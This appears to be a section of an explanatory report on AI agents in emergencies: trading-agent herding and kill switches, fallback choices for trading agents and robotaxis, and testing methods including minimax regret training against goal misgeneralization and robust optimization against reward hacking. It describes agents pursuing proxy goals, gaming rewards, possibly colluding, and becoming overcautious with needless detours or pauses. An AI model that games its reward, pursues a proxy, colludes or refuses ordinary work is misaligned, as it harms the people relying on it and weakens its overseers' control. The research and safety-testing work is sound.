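In her June speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She described joint work with the Bundesbank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements that uses simulations to find out which features of agents make them act as a herd. Researchers could also use this work to test safeguards, such as including public policy goals in the agents' objectives, or a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops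 trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic". The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, reached a similar view. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board noted that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. It prefers people to set and oversee the agent's limits. Those limits have to work when nobody is watching, which makes the choice of fallback more important. The board also suggested that another AI agent might help monitor the steps, but this would add little protection if both relied on the same misleading signal.

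Governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups.

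The Committee still judged that firms made only limited use of agents in the functions the financial system depends on most. It wanted safeguards to increase as agents gain authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

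The third question also raises a problem for kill switches. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that AI systems can't simply be turned off, because other systems depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption. The simulation with half as many value traders shows one way this could happen. A regulator with a market-wide switch would need to know which agents are selling and which are placing the buy orders, and might do better to block only new sales.

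Many traders think the issue is premature. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, interviewed practitioners for *AI in Trading* (2026) and found no fully autonomous AI trading in wholesale markets. Firms mostly used AI for parts of a larger system, such as predicting prices or volumes. Before the AI's output reached the market, they checked it against limits on price, order size and holdings that were set outside the AI. In November, traders still described autonomous agents as "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have a stake in that forecast because it concerns their own jobs. *AI could shrink trader roles* describes senior managers who have begun to ask whether a few supervised agents could replace ten traders.

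The practitioners mainly describe banks and large investors, but small investors can already use such agents. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* lists several brokers that let AI agents place trades for customers. One of them, Robinhood, had reported more than 150,000 accounts of this kind by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. These accounts resemble the simulated ones much more closely than a bank's trading desk does, and may have fewer people checking them.

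### Choosing a fallback for a trading agent

Suppose an agent manages 300 shares for a small investor. The price has just dropped quickly to $95, the agent has asked a person what to do, and nobody has answered. Assume an 80% chance that nothing more happens, a 15% chance of a crash that reverses within the hour, and a 5% chance that the price falls another $10 and stays there.

If the agent freezes, it loses about $5 in missed trades, plus $3,000 if the fall lasts. If it sells everything and buys the shares back later, the two trades cost about $60, or $30 if the fall lasts and it doesn't buy back. But if 399 similar agents also sell in the same few seconds, the price falls by $48, as calculated earlier. The average share then sells for $24 less than expected, which costs each investor $7,200.

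| What happens next | Probability | Freeze | Sell alone | Sell with 399 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80% | $5 | $60 | $7,200 |
| Crash that reverses | 15% | $5 | $60 | $7,200 |
| Lasting fall of $10 | 5% | $3,005 | $30 | $7,200 |
| Average loss | | $155 | $58.50 | $7,200 |

An agent should sell if it is sure it is acting alone, but freezing is better once the chance that the other agents are also selling exceeds about 1 in 74. A trading agent built on a popular model can seldom rule that out, so it should freeze by default.

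The freeze shouldn't last indefinitely, because the danger of a lasting fall may grow. If it does, the agents could sell slowly. In Wang and Saxena's market, spreading 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%, which would cost each of these investors at most about $780. On these figures, selling slowly is better than freezing when the chance of a lasting fall exceeds roughly 26%. The agent should require outside evidence, such as a statement from the company, before accepting a probability that high, because other agents' sales may be causing the price to fall.

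Freezing suits an investor who owns the shares outright. If the agent trades with borrowed money, the lender may sell the shares anyway once the collateral falls too low. Freezing offers no protection then, so the designer has to limit borrowing beforehand. An agent that normally supplies buy orders shouldn't freeze, because that would remove buyers when they are most needed. It could instead keep trading with smaller orders and a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

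### Choosing a fallback for a vehicle

A car can do harm just by stopping, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco did when they blocked an ambulance. In the earlier example of a driverless taxi at a dark traffic signal, a wrong decision costs $1,000 and an answer takes 45 minutes. The emergency has raised the car's error rate to 10%. Waiting costs $5 a minute if the car blocks the junction and 10 cents a minute if it has parked safely. The other error rates below are also invented.

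| Action | Chance of a mistake | Cost of mistakes | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the trip | 10% | $100 | None | $100 |
| Stop at the junction | None | None | $225 | $225 |
| Turn round, then park | 6% | $60 | $4.50 | $64.50 |
| Cross slowly, then park | 3% | $30 | $4.50 | $34.50 |

Stopping at once is the worst choice, although it is the only one in which the car makes no driving mistakes. Crossing slowly and then parking is the best choice if there is somewhere to park.

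Some cars may not find a space when the whole fleet needs one. If a share x of the cars end up blocking the street for this reason, the average cost of this option rises to 34.5 + 220.5x dollars, which exceeds the cost of continuing once x passes about 30%. Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area, so that would be about 250 cars. The operator should find suitable spaces beforehand, away from fire stations and hydrants, and assign one to each car. Cars without a space should keep driving slowly towards a less crowded area.

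Near a wildfire, parking may be the wrong choice even with plenty of space, because the fire can reach the car. The safest time to act is before the car enters a road it can't easily leave. A delivery van that detects signs of an evacuation ahead can take the boulevard instead of the canyon road and lose half an hour if the alarm was false. In the canyon, it would have fewer choices and less time to wait for an answer.

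A van that is already inside should normally turn back while the road is clear, since it was able to drive that stretch minutes ago. It should not turn back if a fire map or an official order shows that the danger is behind it. If evacuees are already leaving in a slow line, the van should join them and follow police directions, because turning round across the line or parking beside it could block the only way out.

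## Training and testing for conditions that rarely occur

After choosing a fallback action, a designer still has to find out whether the agent will take it when it should. An overall accuracy score is a poor guide to this because crises are rare. If one hour in 1,000 falls in a crisis, an agent that decides correctly in 99% of normal hours and in no crisis hours is still right 98.9% of the time.

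### Scoring each regime separately

Testers can expose the problem by scoring normal and crisis hours separately, then weighting each mistake by the harm it does. For example, a mistake might cost $1 in a normal hour and $10,000 in a crisis.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in normal hours | 99% | 98.5% |
| Right in crisis hours | 0% | 90% |
| Right overall | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Average loss per hour | $10.01 | $1.01 |

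Agent A has the better overall score, although its mistakes are ten times as harmful. Agent B is the better choice whenever a mistake in a crisis is more than about six times as harmful as a normal one.

Real records can contain very few examples of dangerous conditions. In the wildfire smoke data used in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), only 0.28% of readings reach hazardous levels, so a forecaster that never predicted hazardous air would be right 99.7% of the time.

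Most training methods maximize an average score. If one hour in 1,000 is a crisis, getting every crisis decision right adds at most 0.1 percentage points to that score, so training can stop before the agent has learned anything about crises.

### Minimax regret training

An agent's *regret* in a situation is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Minimax regret training pairs the agent with an adversary, a program that looks for the training situations with the highest regret. As the agent learns to handle them, the adversary moves on to others.

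Regret is more useful here than simple failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an impossible situation produces little regret, because even the best agent fails in it. A routing agent can learn a lot from a case where it ignores a driver's only safe road, but nothing from one where the driver is surrounded by fire.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stay competent in new conditions but pursue a proxy instead of the true goal. In the paper, a level is a situation and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal.

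In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in use. For a routing agent that favors empty roads, evacuations are distinguishing levels and ordinary evenings are not. α might be 1 in 10,000 in training, while β is close to 1 during a fire.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result about each kind of training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and ε is how far from perfect the training may be when it stops.

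- **Maximizing the average:** if α is no larger than ε, some policy that passes as good enough in training will pursue the proxy perfectly in use and fall more than βC short of the best true score.
- **Minimizing the worst regret:** every policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best true score, whatever the mix of levels in use.

Ignoring the true goal in a share α of levels lowers the average score by at most α, so training on the average can miss the mistake, though it may still happen to produce a good policy. The guarantee for regret holds because a policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, act optimally in every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero.

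But an agent near a wildfire often can't tell which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid. Such regret can arise, for example, when two regimes produce identical readings.

#### Experiments in mazes

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" was a good proxy for "go to the cheese". In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the mazes that distinguished the proxy from the real goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting extra ones.

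They compared random sampling from a fixed mix of mazes with two regret-based methods. One stores the highest-regret mazes it has drawn and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes.

With random sampling, the mouse kept following the proxy until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of the training mazes in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the training mazes were distinguishing. When ACCEL was given the exact regret, it succeeded in all three tasks at every share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000.

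#### Where the method failed

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best achievable score. The researchers could find that score by solving each maze, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this as intractable in complex environments. A common substitute is the highest score the agent has achieved in that situation.

This estimate failed in the task with keys and chests. A mouse rarely scored well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimated best score stayed low and the maze seemed to offer little to learn. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling. A routing simulator could have the same fault. If no simulated driver found the one safe road out of a fire, the program would treat the fire as having no safe route and stop training on it.

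The adversary also needs a supply of distinguishing situations. The replay method can only store mazes it has already sampled, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing mazes in the original mix. Designers of a routing simulator should therefore let the adversary add a fire to any ordinary simulated evening.

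The reward has to be correct in rare situations. If a simulator rewards fast arrival but does not penalize burns and smoke, the agent will learn to drive quickly through fires, however many fires the simulator includes.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

Sometimes nobody can write down the correct reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as an existing set of rules. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations the reference policy meets. Many different rewards fit that description, and the agent trains against whichever is worst for it:

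choose the policy π that maximizes the minimum of J(π, R) over all such rewards R

Here J(π, R) is the average reward R that policy π earns. Liu and colleagues solved the inner minimum exactly. Measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, it is

worst-case gain = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's gain on the proxy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's.

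Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 on the proxy. The worst-case gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 if D is 2, but 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 if D is 5. So the same proxy gain is less trustworthy when the agent gets it by behaving very differently.

Liu and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least this large if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the agent takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same situations.

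They compared their method with ORPO, an earlier one that also penalizes departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. The reference policy scores 0 in each task.

| Task | True gain, ORPO | True gain, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
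| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language-model training | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, as expected, since it maximizes the worst case. Its true gain was lower than ORPO's in three of the five. In the pandemic task, though, the new method did better than the reference policy and ORPO did worse, which is the kind of failure the new method is meant to prevent.

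All five worst cases are still below zero, so the theorem limited the possible loss but did not guarantee a gain. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features had worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. Both became losses when Liu and colleagues let the reward depend on features they had left out of training.

#### Whether the method covers a reversal

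Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree exactly in normal hours and are exact opposites in one crisis hour out of 1,000. If rewards vary equally in both kinds of hour, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. A proxy can therefore correlate very highly with the true reward and still reverse completely in a crisis.

The theorem's guarantee covers this case, but only on average. An agent that gained 1 in every normal hour and lost 1 in every crisis hour would have an average gain of 0.998, so it would satisfy the guarantee despite failing in every crisis, as agent A did.

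If no crisis occurred under the reference policy, the correlation gives no information about how the agent will perform in one. Liu and colleagues point out that the worst-case reward can then be arbitrarily bad, and their theorem applies only to agents that stay out of such situations. The method can discourage an agent from seeking out unfamiliar conditions for a higher score, but it can't prevent an event such as a wildfire from creating those conditions.

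### When crisis training makes an agent overcautious

An agent that trains on many crises may learn that crises are common. In the worked example at the start, a road was empty on 5% of normal trips and 90% of crisis trips. An agent that trained on equal numbers of both would put the chance of a crisis at 95% whenever it saw the road empty. If only one trip in 10,000 is a crisis trip, the actual chance is about 1 in 560. Designers can keep the extra crisis examples and correct the result by dividing the agent's odds of a crisis by 9,999, the real ratio of normal trips to crisis trips.

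Minimax regret training doesn't use the base rate of crises. With the illustrative risks from that example, wrongly choosing the busy road adds 0.0001 to the chance of harm in normal times, and wrongly choosing the empty one adds 0.18 in a crisis. Suppose the agent can't tell the regimes apart and picks the empty road with probability q. Its regret is 0.0001(1 − q) in normal times and 0.18q in a crisis. Training minimizes the larger of the two, which is smallest when they are equal, at a q of about 1 in 1,800. The agent would therefore avoid empty roads on more than 99.9% of trips even if crises came only once in a million trips, a rate at which the empty road is clearly safer overall. Minimax regret suits designers who can't estimate how often crises occur, but any who can should use the estimate.

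Robust optimization has a similar setting, r. Lowering it makes the agent trust the proxy less. In the traffic task, the reference policy scored −1,004 on the original scale. Training with r at 0.3 improved the score to −750, but training at 0.1 produced −1,428, worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they evaluated worst cases at 0.1, the policy trained at 0.3 still did better than the one trained at 0.1.

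Testers should also run the agent through ordinary weeks and count needless detours, trading pauses and requests for help. As with a detector's false alarms, the team has to decide how many it can accept.

### A testing procedure

#### Replay past emergencies

In a replay, the agent receives each reading at the time it would have arrived. A replay of the Skirball fire should show a road closure when the report reached Waze, not when the police blocked the road. Otherwise the test removes the delay that caused much of the trouble.

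Recorded traffic doesn't react to the agent. If the agent sends 500 cars down a road, the recording still shows the traffic that was there in 2017. A replay can test whether the agent recognizes an emergency and makes a sensible first decision, but testers need a simulation to see the effects of that decision.

#### Hold out whole events

Testers often set aside a random fifth of the records and train the agent on the rest. Readings from one storm, which resemble one another, end up in both sets, so the agent is tested on a storm it has partly seen. Splitting by date can cause the same problem, because the early hours of a fire may fall in training and the later hours in the test. Reserving all the records from an event for testing avoids this.

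The way data are split for training and testing can change how accurate a model appears. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted how many customers would lose power in each county of the US East Coast on 28 days with widespread outages. With a random split, the average error was 1,807 customers. It rose to 2,186 when they held out one state at a time, and to 2,766 when they held out one event at a time, about 53% higher than with the random split.

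On whole events, no model did meaningfully better than a forecast that gave every county the same average number. This comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the average came from the test event itself and nobody would know it beforehand. When the models predicted the percentage of customers instead, they consistently beat the simple forecast for hurricanes, but not for winter storms or other events.

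Training on data from other emergencies can help a model predict traffic during a hurricane evacuation. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation*, Rahman and Hasan (2022) trained a model on normal Florida traffic, where its typical error was 227 vehicles an hour. During the evacuation for Hurricane Irma, the error rose to 1,441. Adapting the model with evacuation data reduced it to 400, but some of that data came from Irma itself, and equivalent data for a new storm would not be available before its evacuation began.

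In *A Dynamic Graph Learning Framework for Network-Wide Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuations*, Rafi and Hasan (2026) trained a traffic prediction model on 11 earlier hurricanes and tested it on Hurricane Milton. The typical error was 460 vehicles an hour, while traffic averaged 1,838 vehicles an hour. In a second test, they trained only on storms before Hurricane Ian and tested on Ian, and the typical error was 413 vehicles an hour.

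#### Remove or reverse each signal

Every signal from the audit needs its own test. The next table gives one for the underpass sensor in the earlier delivery example, which reports "dry" when deep water short-circuits it.

| What the tester changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The sensor sends nothing | Record "unknown" and avoid the underpass |
| The sensor repeats an hour-old reading | Notice the age and treat it as missing |
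| The sensor reports "dry" in deep water | Notice the heavy rain and avoid the underpass |
| The rain gauge fails too | Avoid the underpass and ask a person |

In their hurricane study, Rafi and Hasan tested how missing data affected their model's error at one freeway detector. As Milton approached, the number of working detectors in Florida fell sharply. Hiding the five nearest upstream detectors for all six hours of input raised the percentage error only from 18.8% to 19.1%. This suggests that the model can handle a few gaps. The test didn't cover detectors that keep sending wrong readings, which would be closer to a reversal.

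#### Run live drills and test agents together

A drill can test what a simulation leaves out, such as whether anybody answers the phone. A city could go further than Waze's drills by closing one quiet street for an hour and checking which navigation apps still send a test driver there. It could also call a robotaxi company's emergency hotline unannounced at five in the afternoon and time how long the company takes to answer.

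Some failures appear only when many agents act at once, as happened when hundreds of simulated trading agents sold together. Testers should therefore put a whole fleet of agents through the same emergency at the same time, with no more staff, parking spaces or buyers than would be available in a real one.

### A traffic model in a real wildfire

In *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction*, Rafi and Hasan (2026) tested whether a model trained only on routine traffic data still works in a wildfire evacuation. They trained it on hourly readings from 1,820 freeway detectors around Los Angeles, covering October to December 2024. They then tested it, without retraining, on data from 37 hours of the Palisades and Eaton fires in January 2025.

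The model used the previous six hours of traffic to predict how many vehicles would pass each detector in each of the next six hours. It received no fire maps, evacuation orders or road closures. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in traffic that the predictions account for. I-210 is the major freeway closest to the Eaton fire.

| Hours ahead | Typical error, all detectors (vehicles an hour) | R², all detectors | R², I-210 |
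|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 473 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 595 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Across all six horizons, the typical error was 435 vehicles an hour, against average traffic of 3,649, and R² was 0.96. These are good results for a model with no information about the fires, but they obscure its weakest area, I-210, where the average percentage error rose from 12% one hour ahead to 25% six hours ahead. Many of the other detectors were far from either fire, on freeways where the usual difference between night and rush-hour traffic makes a high R² easier to reach.

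Rafi and Hasan don't give the model's error for an ordinary January week, so we can't tell how much the fires increased it. But the effect can be large, as in the Irma result, where a model trained on normal traffic became six times less accurate.

When the researchers removed what the model had learned about each detector's location, the error rose from 435 to 593, but it rose only to 461 when they removed information from neighbouring detectors. The model therefore relied heavily on each location's usual pattern, which an evacuation can disrupt. The researchers also dropped detectors with many missing or zero readings and filled smaller gaps with estimates. Before relying on the result, an auditor should check whether this removed any roads that the fires had emptied or cut off.

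The study supports using routine data to forecast freeway congestion during an evacuation. But the model predicts only traffic, and the study doesn't test whether an empty road is safe.

### How much a pass proves

An agent that fails in a fraction f of crises has a (1 − f)^n chance of passing n independent tests. With 30 tests and a failure rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. Thirty passes in 30 tests are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that fails in almost one crisis out of ten.

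| Independent crisis tests, all passed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single failure in 30 tests raises the limit to about 15%.

The tests have to be independent, and crisis records seldom are. The Palisades and Eaton fires began on the same day in the same county, so the readings from 1,820 detectors are closer to one test than to thousands. If an agent either passes or fails all the replays of a given fire, then 30 replays of three fires amount to only three tests. Even if the agent passes all three, a failure rate of 63% is still possible. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) warns of the same problem with test scores that rest on few independent units.

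Using the same tests repeatedly weakens them further. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent, each of which fails in 20% of crises. If the failures are independent, each version has an 11% chance of passing all ten tests in a set, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 90%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that each look at the test results can influence the next choice of model or threshold, even if the model never trains on the test data. The team should set some events aside and not test on them until it has finished making changes.

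Simulations can supply 300 tests in an afternoon, but they cover only the kinds of crises that the simulator's designers thought of. Tests based on past events are similarly limited, because the next crisis may be of a different kind. Waymo, for example, faced a blackout and then a flood.

Learned models can sometimes handle conditions outside their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which AI weather models did poorly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. In its own evaluation of 178 cyclones, newer models improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar advantage for extreme heat. But a record heatwave obeys the same physics as an ordinary one, whereas an agent that has learned that empty roads are safe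 has no similar pattern that still holds in an evacuation.

Testers can get some evidence of how an agent will handle unfamiliar emergencies by leaving one type out of its training. For example, they can train it on fires and floods, test it on blackouts, and then repeat the process with each of the other two types left out. The agent may do far worse on the type left out than on familiar ones, as Canale's security system did. Even if it passed every time, testers would have only three tests of how it copes with a new type.
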